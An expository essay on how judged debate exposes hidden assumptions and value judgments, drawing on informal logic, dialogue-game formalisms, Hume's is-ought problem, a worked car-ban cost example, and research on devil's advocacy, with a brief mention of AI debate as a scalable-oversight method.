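# Judged debate as a way to expose hidden assumptions in contested claims

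## Hidden assumptions, value judgments and the roles in a judged debate

In a judged debate about a contested claim, two debaters defend opposing answers to a question in front of a third party. Each must justify any assertion the other doubts, until they reach statements that everyone involved accepts. Trials in common-law countries work similarly, with opposing lawyers and a judge or jury who had not taken a side beforehand. Part of the procedure's appeal is that it challenges unstated premises, some of which turn out to be value judgments rather than factual claims.

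### What arguments leave out

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informal Logic*, someone tells you to bring an umbrella to work today because heavy rain is forecast after lunch. The *claim* is the statement the speaker wants you to believe, here that you should take an umbrella. A *premise* is a statement given as a reason for the claim, here the forecast.

The argument also depends on afternoon forecasts usually being right, which the speaker never mentioned. This is a *hidden assumption*, or implicit premise, meaning an unstated premise that an argument needs or relies on. Another is that staying dry is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella all day. That assumption is also a *value judgment*, a statement about what is good, right or worth more rather than about what is the case. Better weather data would not settle it, because somebody who hates carrying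 things and doesn't mind getting wet could accept the forecast and still leave the umbrella at home.

If the two of them argued about it for long enough, they would probably reach a statement neither wanted to dispute, such as that rain soaks people who have no cover. A statement that both debaters and the judge accept without further justification is an *axiom* of that debate. Unlike an axiom in geometry, it need not be self-evident, or even true, and the same statement may be the main point of dispute in a debate between other people.

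Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*. Some also use the term for arguments with an unstated conclusion, which matter less here. According to Macmillan's *Using Reason and Common Sense*, Aristotle used the word for an ordinary sentence that joins a claim to a reason and depends on the audience agreeing with an unstated assumption. David and Hunter (2025), in *A Logic-based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps*, start from the observation that most real-world arguments are enthymemes, and that software for analysing arguments therefore has to fill in the gaps.

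According to David and Hunter, speakers usually leave gaps in their arguments because they take some knowledge to be shared and see no need to repeat it. This is mostly harmless, but it causes problems when the speaker misjudges what the listener shares. In 2002 a New Hampshire newspaper reported that a Humane Society co-ordinator supported a prison sentence for an organiser of dog fights because the minor penalties normal for misdemeanours were not a sufficient deterrent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two implicit premises in this argument: that penalties for crimes should deter, and that prison would deter better. Researchers could collect evidence on whether prison deters, but whether penalties should deter is a value judgment. Someone who thinks the goal of punishment is restitution can reject that premise, and the argument with it, without disputing any facts. Nothing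 suggests the co-ordinator was hiding the premise, which probably seemed too obvious to mention.

Sometimes the speaker has not noticed the premise, typically because it came with a habit or method that somebody else chose. Sometimes the speaker benefits from leaving it unstated. The same encyclopedia entry analyses an advertisement in which a giant bottle of vodka splashes over a sleepy hamlet and turns everything inside the splash into a glittering city, with the words "Just Add Vodka". The picture is a reason to buy vodka only if exciting urban nightlife is preferable to a quiet night in a village. Plenty of people would deny that if they saw it in print, but they don't notice it in the picture.

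Working out what a speaker left unsaid takes interpretation, since more than one premise will often fill the gap. "Nobody should ever get wet" would complete the umbrella argument, and so would "a soaking today would be a nuisance". Informal logicians often appeal to the *principle of charity*, which favours the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible. That often means supplying the weakest premise that still connects the reasons to the conclusion. This is a good rule for a reader who has only the text, because it keeps them from refuting claims nobody made. But the most charitable premise may not be the one the speaker had in mind, and when the speaker is present, an opponent can ask which premise they meant.

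The philosopher Stephen Toulmin built a model of argument around such questions in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through its best-known example, in which someone claims that Harry is a British subject. For Toulmin, a claim is an assertion the speaker is committed to and must justify when challenged, so a listener can ask what it is based on. The speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener may still ask why that would make him a British subject. The answer is the *warrant*, the link from reason to claim, which here is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.

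The word "generally" weakens the conclusion to "presumably" and leaves room for exceptions. Harry's parents might have been aliens, or he might since have become an American. If the listener doubts the warrant, the speaker has to provide *backing* for it, in this case the statutes on nationality.

Toulmin also noticed that warrants of the same form can have very different backing. "A whale will be a mammal" rests on a system of zoological classification, and "a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim" rests on statistics about religious belief. The difference isn't apparent until someone asks for the backing. "Penalties for crimes should deter" can also serve as a warrant, and its backing is likely to be a view about what punishment is for.

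### Where value judgments hide

The word "should" at least gives a warning. Many value judgments come without one, inside sentences that sound like plain reports.

Some value judgments are hidden in single words. Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "selfish" *thick* because they both evaluate an act and describe it, whereas "bad" tells the listener almost nothing beyond the evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a bad act can count as selfish only if the person put their own interests ahead of other people's to some degree. "Safe" often works in a similar way. An engineer who calls a bridge safe conveys something about how likely it is to collapse, and also that this likelihood is acceptably low. Two engineers could agree exactly on the likelihood and still disagree about whether the bridge is safe.

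A simple test is to describe the case in neutral terms and see whether someone could accept the description but reject the value judgment. The encyclopedia's example is "lewd". A person can agree that something was an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it, which suggests that the condemnation does not come from the description.

Philosophers dispute whether every thick word can be separated this neatly into description and evaluation. On a common reading, John McDowell argues that an outsider who did not understand a community's evaluations could never learn to predict which acts its members would call by such a word, so no neutral description will cover exactly the same cases. This would be a problem for anyone hoping to translate a whole moral vocabulary into neutral terms, but less of one for debaters, who usually need only agree on what happened in one case and can then argue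 about whether it was bad.

Other value judgments are hidden in the choice of what to measure. The finding that long commutes go with lower well-being is partly an ordinary statistical result, but it also depends on a decision about what counts as well-being. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* describes three traditions in psychology that decide this differently. One measures the balance of positive over negative emotions, often by asking people how they feel at various moments. Another asks people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. The third looks for flourishing, meaning such things as competence, good relationships and a sense of achievement. Choosing one of these measures involves taking a position on what it means for a life to go well.

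Alexandrova calls an empirical hypothesis a *mixed claim* if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. The researcher may have made that judgment deliberately, or may just as easily have followed a procedure that the founders of the research programme adopted years before. In the second case, the claim still presupposes the judgment, even though nobody now on the project remembers making it.

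The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought science could avoid the problem because a scientist can *estimate* how far a case shows the features of some ideal without *appraising* it, that is, without endorsing the ideal. On this view, the researcher should report only that commuters score lower on life satisfaction. Alexandrova disagrees and wants some claims to stay mixed, since one goal of the field is to learn which states are good for people. Whoever is right about science, Nagel's distinction is still useful in a debate because an opponent can accept the score and dispute what it stands for.

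The claim "The country is doing better, because GDP rose" assumes that gross domestic product, the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, is a fair measure of how a country is doing. According to a London School of Economics summary, critics object that GDP omits housework and childcare, includes harmful activities such as pollution, and is insensitive to inequality. *Beyond GDP*, an OECD report on measuring economic and social progress, states that "what we measure affects what we do". A government that uses GDP to guide policy also adopts GDP's choices about what to count.

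Deciding that the evidence is strong enough can also hide a value judgment. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is sufficient, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. Most people would want far more certainty about the drug, even if the statistics of the two tests were identical, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

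In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas works through the example of animal studies of dioxins, a group of pollutants. Some unexposed animals will usually develop cancer too, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the groups counts as an effect of the chemical. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors at once. A false alarm may lead to needless regulation, while a missed danger leaves people exposed to a carcinogen, and toxicology cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger.

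Richard Jeffrey rejected the argument, holding that a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave acceptance to others. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what that probability is. Isaac Levi objected that the argument confuses decisions about what to believe with decisions about how to act. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders, including Douglas, have refuted neither objection.

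The objections may be right, but they mainly concern who should make the value judgment, which still has to be made. Deciding whether to ban a chemical requires deciding how much evidence is enough, and a debater who says "the evidence shows no danger" has already made that decision without saying so.

### The bare protocol

In a judged debate, two debaters take turns defending opposed answers to a question. Either may issue a *challenge*, which obliges the other to justify an assertion or withdraw it. A *commitment* is anything a debater must defend or retract, including hidden assumptions. For example, the co-ordinator in the dog-fighting case would be committed to the view that penalties should deter, even without stating it. A third party may act as a *judge*, who decides which debater has made the better case, or a *moderator*, who enforces the rules and steers the exchange without picking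 a winner. Many formats give each debater an *assigned stance*, a position to argue for regardless of personal opinion.

Real formats vary these parts. In one of the two set-ups in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI debaters argued before a human judge over whether a factual claim was true. In each of three rounds, one debater spoke, then the other, then the judge, who could question either side or ask for clarification. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead had the debaters write simultaneously in each round, seeing only the earlier rounds, because previous work had found that speaking second can bias the judge in that debater's favour. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which leaves little room to follow a chain of challenges very far.

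AI researchers took up judged debate because of *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a solution in 2018. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes their scheme, in which two AI systems argue over their answers to a hard question. After hearing both sides, a human who may not fully understand the question approves one answer.

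## How challenges trace a claim back to its axioms

A challenge achieves little if the debater can later ignore the answer they gave, so someone has to record what each side has said and granted. The philosopher Charles Hamblin set out simple rules for this in *Fallacies* (1970). Walton (2011) explains them in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*. Two players take turns, and each has a *commitment store*, a running list of statements. A statement joins a player's list when the player asserts it, agrees to it, or says other things that clearly imply it, whether or not the player believes it. Players can also retract a statement, ask "Why?" about one, or point out a contradiction in the other player's list and ask the other player to resolve it.

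A player who is asked "Why A?" can withdraw A or support it. In Hamblin's system, supporting A with a reason B puts two statements on the list: B, and "if B, then A". People in conversation usually state only B, but many hidden assumptions are part of "if B, then A". Because that statement is also on the list, the opponent can ask "Why?" about it, much as Toulmin's listener asks why being born in Bermuda would make Harry British.

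Walton illustrates the rules with an argument about a garden rake. Alfred says that Bob stole it from Kathy. When Dana asks why, Alfred answers that Bob took it from Kathy's yard. When Dana asks why again, Alfred answers that Mary saw it happen. Dana objects that Mary has lied before. Alfred then demands proof that Bob did *not* steal it, and Dana replies that Bob has a bill of sale. Alfred had been assuming that the rake was Kathy's. Dana spent two turns on whether Bob took it, and might have found the assumption sooner by asking why taking it was stealing.

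Withdrawing a statement also affects the rest of the list. In an example from *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999), Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold because, according to John, the almanac says so. His argument has two unstated premises, that John is right about the almanac and that the almanac is right about the weather. When Olga challenges the almanac, Peter drops it and cites weather reports instead. Krabbe proposes that Peter has then withdrawn the whole almanac argument, including the part about John, but not the claim about the weather. If Olga then asks whether John is trustworthy, she is attacking something Peter no longer relies on.

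Krabbe also separates assertions from *concessions*, which are statements a debater merely agrees to so that the other can use them. A debater does not have to defend a concession. Otherwise Peter could ask Olga to agree that the almanac is right and then demand that she prove it.

### Commitments nobody has voiced

Hamblin's list covers what the players have said and what clearly follows from it. Walton and Krabbe added a second list. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1993) divides a debater's commitments into a light side, which the debater has expressed openly, and a dark side, which others can only infer from what the debater has said or done elsewhere. "Dark" means only that the commitments are hidden, sometimes even from the person who holds them.

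One of Walton's cases concerns the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that had proposed a much larger national health-care system. Critics objected that conservatives are supposed to oppose government bureaucracy where private firms could provide the service. They inferred this commitment from the foundation's general politics rather than from an explicit statement. The foundation's defenders answered that there was such a thing as "progressive conservatism". The critics had brought a commitment into the open, but they had not shown that the foundation held it in the form they supposed.

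Actions can also be evidence of what a person is committed to. Walton imagines a man who has often told his wife that family comes before work, but who then wants to stay in a business meeting while his daughter is ill at day care. His wife can reasonably ask which he is really committed to. In *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, Caminada points to similar questioning in Socrates' conversations, critical interviews and cross-examination, where sharp questions push a person towards commitments.

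In some of Walton's formal games, if a player denies a dark-side commitment, it moves at once to the light side, where the opponent can use it as a premise. Krabbe suggests also barring players from retracting such a commitment for the rest of the debate. When Peter reminds Olga that she has always trusted the almanac completely, she has to let him rely on it.

These rules work in a formal game because the dark side is a definite list that somebody can check, but real debaters have no such list. A debater who says "I never assumed that" may be dodging or telling the truth, and the judge has to decide which from the debater's other statements and behaviour.

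Walton thinks that a debate that resolves nothing can still be worthwhile if it brings these commitments out. He calls this the *maieutic* function of debate, from the Greek for midwifery, after Socrates' claim to help other people give birth to ideas. Forrai (2016), in *Clarifying our Ideas in Persuasion Dialogue*, finds that Walton's analysis does little to explain how debate clarifies ideas. On Forrai's account, people clarify their ideas by replacing narrow views with ones that make their thinking more coherent. If that is right, some of the premises that come out under questioning are ones the debater did not hold beforehand but worked out in order to answer.

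### Challenges that fit the form of a statement

Asking "Why?" works on any statement, but some statements allow a more precise challenge. From the late 1950s the German philosophers Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed dialogue games in which the permitted challenge depends on the statement's logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives the rules, which in plain words are these:

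| Statement | Challenge | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Pick one half and ask for it | State that half |
| A or B | Ask which | State A, or state B |
| If A, then B | State A | State B |
| Not A | State A | None, though the defender may challenge A |
| Everything is F | Pick a thing | State that it is F |
| Something is F | Ask which thing | Name one and state that it is F |

If a debater claims that a policy is both cheap and popular, the opponent chooses which half to challenge and picks the one that looks weaker. If the debater claims only that it is cheap or popular, the debater chooses which half to defend, and picks the one that looks stronger.

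The proponent, the player who put forward the original claim, may make an elementary statement (one with no logical parts) only if the opponent has already made it. This rule applies only to the proponent, who therefore has to win using elementary statements the opponent has supplied. A player with no move left loses.

Winning once proves little, because the opponent may have played badly. Suppose the proponent claims "A, and if A then A". The opponent will lose by challenging the second half, which is trivially true, but will win by asking for the first, because the proponent has no right to state A. In these games a claim counts as logically valid only if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does. Likewise, an assumption may survive one debate because nobody asked about it.

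### The price of a car ban

Suppose Marta claims that the city should ban cars from its centre, and Tom claims that it should not. Tom asks her why, and she answers that a ban would prevent 12 deaths a year. Her answer also commits her to a link between this reason and her claim, namely that if a ban would prevent that many deaths, the city should have one. Tom has read the same traffic study and accepts the number, so he challenges the link.

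He points out that the ban would cost 40 million euros a year, and Marta accepts that figure too. He asks whether she would still want the ban if it cost 40 billion, and she says no. So she can't be relying on the principle that the city should prevent deaths at any price. She replaces the link with two narrower statements: that the city should adopt a measure if and only if its benefits are worth at least as much as its costs, and that preventing 12 deaths is worth at least 40 million euros.

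Dividing 40 million by 12 gives about 3.33 million, so Marta's argument now needs the premise that preventing a death is worth at least 3.33 million euros. She didn't say this at the start, and she may never have thought about it. Tom has the same problem, because Marta can ask him why the city should *not* ban cars. If he answers that the ban costs more than it is worth, he is committed to the view that preventing a death is worth less than 3.33 million euros.

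Suppose that, when pressed for a figure, Marta says 5 million and Tom says 2 million. Their commitments now look like this:

| | Marta | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented each year | 12 | 12 |
| Cost each year | 40 million euros | 40 million euros |
| Adopt a measure only if it is worth its cost | Yes | Yes |
| Worth of preventing one death | 5 million euros | 2 million euros |
| Worth of preventing 12 deaths | 60 million euros | 24 million euros |
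| Should the city ban cars? | Yes, 60 is more than 40 | No, 24 is less than 40 |

The first three rows can serve as axioms of this debate if the judge also accepts them. Marta and Tom's disagreement comes entirely from the fourth. Better traffic data might still lead them to agree, but only if it greatly changed the estimate of deaths prevented. On Marta's figure, the ban is worth its cost if it prevents at least 8 deaths, and on Tom's, only if it prevents at least 20. For any estimate from 8 to 19, they would still disagree.

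The example is simpler than any real debate. It leaves out injuries, cleaner air and the convenience of driving, and it counts every death equally. Each of these choices is another premise that either debater could challenge.

### Why facts alone do not yield an "ought"

Marta and Tom's disagreement didn't come from overlooking some fact about traffic. According to an argument usually credited to David Hume, this kind of disagreement is always possible. Hume noticed that writers on morality would describe how things are and then start saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers have since turned this complaint into *Hume's law*, the thesis that purely factual premises never entail an "ought". Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion can't be false while the premises are all true, and an argument is *valid* if its premises entail its conclusion.

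Marta and Tom accept the same facts and reach opposite conclusions without contradicting themselves, so the facts alone entail neither conclusion. A valid argument for or against the ban also needs a value judgment.

Lorenzen's game gives the same result. Suppose the proponent claims that if a ban would prevent 12 deaths and cost 40 million euros, the city should ban cars. The opponent challenges this by stating the two facts, which the proponent may now use. The proponent must then state that the city should ban cars, but loses because the opponent has not said so and no challenge to the two facts will produce that statement. To win, the proponent needs the opponent to grant the value premise that those facts would make a ban right. The proponent could then state the facts back, get the opponent to state the conclusion, and repeat it.

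This assumes that Tom can hear all the facts and coherently refuse the conclusion. Foot (1958) doubted this in *Moral Arguments*. Nobody would describe a man who heard all the evidence about the shape of the earth and then asked why he should believe it was round. We would want to know how he answered the evidence, and Foot found it remarkable that philosophers did not ask the same in ethics. Tom does have an answer, which is that he values a prevented death at 2 million euros. Foot's objection would apply better to an opponent who rejected the ban and could give no reason.

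The best-known logical objection came from Arthur Prior in 1960. Pigden (2025) explains it with two arguments in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*. The first starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It concludes that either this is true or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This is valid because "A or B" follows from A. The second takes that conclusion as a premise, adds the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and concludes that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This argument is also valid.

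If the "either-or" sentence is a value judgment, the first argument derives a value judgment from a fact. If it isn't, the second argument derives one, that New Zealanders ought to be shot, from two factual premises. Hume's law as usually stated is false in either case.

Several philosophers have repaired it. Pigden's repair starts from the observation that the moral part of the first conclusion doesn't affect the argument's validity. Replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" leaves the argument just as valid, so it gives no support to shooting anyone. Gerhard Schurz proved a related result that also covers systems in which "ought" is a logical word.

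Russell's repair keeps the facts fixed and varies the standard for what is ideal. In the car example, the 12 deaths and the 40 million euros stay the same, but lowering the worth of a prevented death from 5 million to 2 million changes "the city should ban cars" from true to false. Russell proved that premises which stay true through every such change cannot entail a conclusion that some change would make false, unless the premises guarantee the conclusion whatever the standard. Prior's first argument falls under the exception, because if tea-drinking is common in England, the "either-or" sentence is true regardless of what ought to happen to New Zealanders. The premises of his second argument, taken together, are not purely factual.

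Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the fact that a city cannot ban cars entails that it has no obligation to, and Tom could win by showing that the city is unable to do it. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, treats this as a special case in which the usual reason for the barrier fails. Vranas (2010) had similarly argued in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Facts about what is impossible or inevitable can therefore settle some questions about what ought to happen, but they don't help Marta and Tom if the city has a real choice.

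*How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (Searle, 1964) offers a different kind of counterexample. It begins with Jones saying the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars". Provided that Jones was speaking seriously, knew English, was not acting in a play and so on, he thereby promised to pay. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones placed himself under one. Other things being equal, he is therefore under an obligation to pay, and so he ought to pay. Searle argues that the premises this argument needs are facts, truths about how people use words, or truths by definition.

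Critics first objected to the phrase "other things being equal", which seems to mean that no moral reason outweighs the promise. Searle answered by moving the phrase into the conclusion, since "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" would still be an "ought" derived from facts. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, accepts that this avoids the difficulty and disputes the link between promising and obligation instead.

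Pigden compares promising to duelling. The Duke of Wellington challenged the Earl of Winchelsea to a duel over a public insult. By the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have fought or apologised, but someone could understand those rules and still think that nobody should follow them. William Godwin, who plainly knew what a promise was, took much the same view of promises in the 1790s. He thought that you should do what you promised if it is right anyway, and that a promise can't make a wrong act right. So the facts about Jones show only that he ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*. To conclude that he morally ought to pay, we also need the premise that people should follow those rules.

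Searle argued in his defence that obligations require some form of consent, and that Winchelsea had never agreed to be challenged. Pigden replies that people have often believed themselves bound by duties they never agreed to, such as Orestes' duty to avenge his father. Pigden seems to me to have the better argument, but little in the car debate depends on it.

If the mayor had promised a ban, Marta could argue from the promise, and Tom could ask why a mayor's promise should bind the city. Marta cannot apply Searle's argument to the figures for deaths and costs, because they contain no promise.

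Value judgments may be more than opinion even though facts alone don't entail them. Pigden points out that facts about the past don't entail what will happen tomorrow either. People don't usually conclude from this that claims about tomorrow can't be true. There may be a correct figure for the worth of preventing a death, but Marta and Tom can't deduce it from traffic data.

### Where the questions stop

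Tom can still ask why preventing a death is worth 5 million euros. Marta might answer that workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs, and that it comes to about 5 million euros for each expected death. This factual claim about wages supports her figure only if the city should value safety at the rate workers do. That is another value judgment, which Tom can also question.

*Agrippa's trilemma*, named after an ancient Greek sceptic, holds that a chain of justification must go on for ever, return to something it was meant to support, or stop at a statement that nobody has justified. None of these outcomes is satisfying. A debate has to finish, which rules out the endless chain, and a circular argument gives Tom only reasons he already doubts, so in practice the chain stops at an unjustified statement.

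The sceptics took this as a reason to suspend judgment. It is less of a problem for a debate, which only has to reach an axiom that the people present accept. Two transport officials, for example, might both accept a government manual's value for a prevented death and debate only the traffic study. Krabbe holds that a debater who later retracts an axiom has abandoned that debate.

Hamblin considered requiring players to support a challenged statement only with statements both had already accepted, but he thought this rule was unnecessarily strong. It would make a debater reach common ground in one step, and Marta needed several. Some philosophers want to limit the challenges instead. Walton cites Robert Brandom, who exempts statements such as "I have ten fingers" from the duty to defend or retract. Without some limit, a debater could stall forever by asking "Why?" about everything.

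A debater can also avoid presenting any axioms by attacking only the opponent's reasoning. *Logical rhetoric makes illogical debates* (2026), an essay in the student magazine of Amsterdam's Master of Logic, complains that many debaters do this. Giving the two sides opposed claims makes it harder. Tom has to defend the claim that the city should not ban cars, so Marta can find out what he thinks a prevented death is worth.

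### What an argument needs and what its author used

The figure of 3.33 million euros came from Marta's agreement to compare benefits with costs. Other premises would have filled the gap in her original argument. She might have thought that the city should prevent deaths whatever the cost, that pedestrians have a right to safe streets, or that drivers should not impose risks on other people. Each of these would support a ban, but they would commit her to very different positions in other debates.

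Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education, distinguished *needed* assumptions, which an argument requires in order to work, from *used* assumptions, which its author actually relied on. An opponent can look for needed assumptions by studying the argument alone, but finding used assumptions requires learning something about the author's thinking.

Marta's first argument becomes valid with just one added premise, "if a ban would prevent 12 deaths a year, the city should have one", but that premise explains very little. The argument needs the threshold of 3.33 million euros per life only once she has agreed to weigh benefits against costs. Her own figure of 5 million is higher than necessary, since 4 million would have been enough. If Tom had opened by saying that she put a price of 3.33 million euros on a life, she could fairly have replied that she had been thinking about rights.

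Tom can test what Marta is relying on by changing the case. If the ban cost 70 million euros, the threshold would rise to about 5.83 million per death, and someone who really uses a figure of 5 million should stop supporting the ban. If Marta still supports it, either her figure is higher than she said or she has some other reason. Her answers are imperfect evidence of her reasoning, because people can make up a principle on the spot to fit what they have already said. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably people identify such premises.

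### When people disagree about weight

Some critics doubt that real disputes can be taken apart like this. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explained why he turns down grant applications for projects that map arguments as premises and conclusions. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, nothing follows about whether lockdowns were bad until someone estimates the size of the harm, adds the other harms, subtracts the benefits, settles on a particular lockdown policy and adopts a theory of what is good. Even then, a critic might say that lockdowns violated civil rights and that the calculation is irrelevant.

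Alexander adds that disputes rarely come from a false fact or a named fallacy. He had been on a panel about why people disagree over the dangers of AI, and neither side of that dispute had made a mistake that the other could point to. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument that AI could improve explosively fast, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly, as they usually have.

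Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, which makes argument maps. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a reply that the AI model Claude rewrote in Alexander's style, Joyce accepts that the important disagreements are usually about how to weigh different kinds of evidence. But Joyce thinks the long list of further questions about lockdowns is exactly what a map should contain, with evidence and objections for each question. The links need not be strict deductions, since a map can record that one statement makes another less probable. The Society Library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. It took about 8,000 hours of research and was still unfinished when the grant ran out.

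Joyce is right that weighing can often be written down as a premise. Marta and Tom were weighing lives against money, and their disagreement came down to whether a prevented death is worth 3.33 million euros. They could reduce it to that question because both lives and money could be put in euros. The people on Alexander's panel could state a premise too, perhaps that a theoretical argument without precedent deserves little trust, and an opponent could challenge it. But two people might both accept that premise and mean quite different amounts of trust by "little", with no threshold to show them where they disagree.

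The size of the Diablo Canyon map also supports part of Alexander's case. Joyce intends such maps mainly for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote, and these readers can take their time. Two debaters in front of a judge have time for only a few branches, so the judge hears about hidden assumptions largely according to which statements the debaters choose to challenge.

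## What an opponent adds to a single reasoner

Marta could have kept asking herself "Why?" until she worked out what price she puts on preventing a death. The argument for giving her an opponent has three premises: people rarely notice their own assumptions, an opponent does not share them, and an opponent gains by attacking the weakest one.

Most of what people assume has never caused them trouble, so they have had no reason to think about it. They can still search for their assumptions deliberately. Marta could write down everything that would have to be true for the ban to be a good idea, or imagine that the city came to regret it and ask what went wrong. Either exercise takes less effort than a debate and would probably reveal some assumptions. But an assumption has to occur to her before she can write it down, and she will look hardest where she already has doubts.

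Someone who starts from different beliefs does not have that difficulty. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that the Catholic Church invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood. One of his complaints was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. Church officials are unlikely to have listed "it is good to convert people" among their assumptions. They heard Hitchens out and decided that his argument was irrelevant, so he exposed a value judgment but did not change it. But few opponents differ as much as Hitchens and the Vatican. Two transport economists arguing about the car ban would have learned the same methods and might well overlook the same things.

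Rivalry also gives an opponent a motive to expose weak premises. A colleague who notices one may let it pass out of politeness, while a debater will attack it. But debaters win with whatever most impresses the judge, which could be pointing out a slip of the tongue. They also have good reason not to challenge a weak premise that both sides need. Tom never questioned the rule that a measure should be worth its cost, because his own case depended on it.

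### Rival plans and devil's advocates

Management researchers have studied organised opposition for more than fifty years. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Richard Mason argued that a good planning method should expose the assumptions behind a plan, so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest better ones. His method, *dialectical inquiry*, confronts the plan with a rival plan that rests on different assumptions. Mason tried it on strategic planning at one company, RMK Abrasives, and reported that it revealed assumptions, but a single case cannot show how many of them the managers would have found anyway. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann later turned the idea into a procedure in *Assumptional Analysis* (1979), in which planners uncover their key assumptions, analyse the effect of each and then challenge them.

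In *devil's advocacy*, a critic attacks the plan but doesn't have to propose another. The name comes from an office the Catholic Church created in 1587, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood. Richard Cosier suggested that a devil's advocate might bring out the same assumptions as dialectical inquiry without anyone having to prepare a second plan. A judged debate in which Tom must defend the opposite claim is closer to dialectical inquiry, because his claim needs premises too.

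Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking in a 1986 laboratory experiment. Groups that used either form of opposition produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the group's decision and more eager to keep working together.

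In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found in new data that groups with built-in opposition produced significantly better assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups did not. This comes close to comparing opposition with a single reasoner, but the average member is a fairly low standard, since a group could meet it by adopting its best member's work.

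Later studies reached different conclusions about which form of opposition is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy took longer but produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result. In two experiments reported in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left them in the best long-term position, and they liked it more than either alternative.

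In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies since Mason's. The case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy. Fjermestad points out that the field studies, unlike the experiments, involved real leadership, which may explain some of the difference.

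There is more agreement that some opposition is better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. They also cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began. However, De Dreu and Weingart's own meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their tasks tended to perform worse. This correlation doesn't establish that conflict harmed performance, since failing teams probably argue more.

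### Sincere and role-played dissent

The members of those disagreeing teams believed what they said. A devil's advocate may not, and Nemeth has argued for years that this matters.

In an experiment that Nemeth began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000, as the researchers had expected from earlier tests. The messages they read from one another were prewritten. Some read only messages that agreed with them. Others read one person's arguments for a high award, and believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

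Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for the position they already held.

A second experiment tested whether it helps for a group to know that its devil's advocate believes the assigned position. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same script each time. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate believed the script, some knew that the devil's advocate didn't, and some didn't know either way. This knowledge made no difference. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the accomplice dissented without being assigned the role of devil's advocate.

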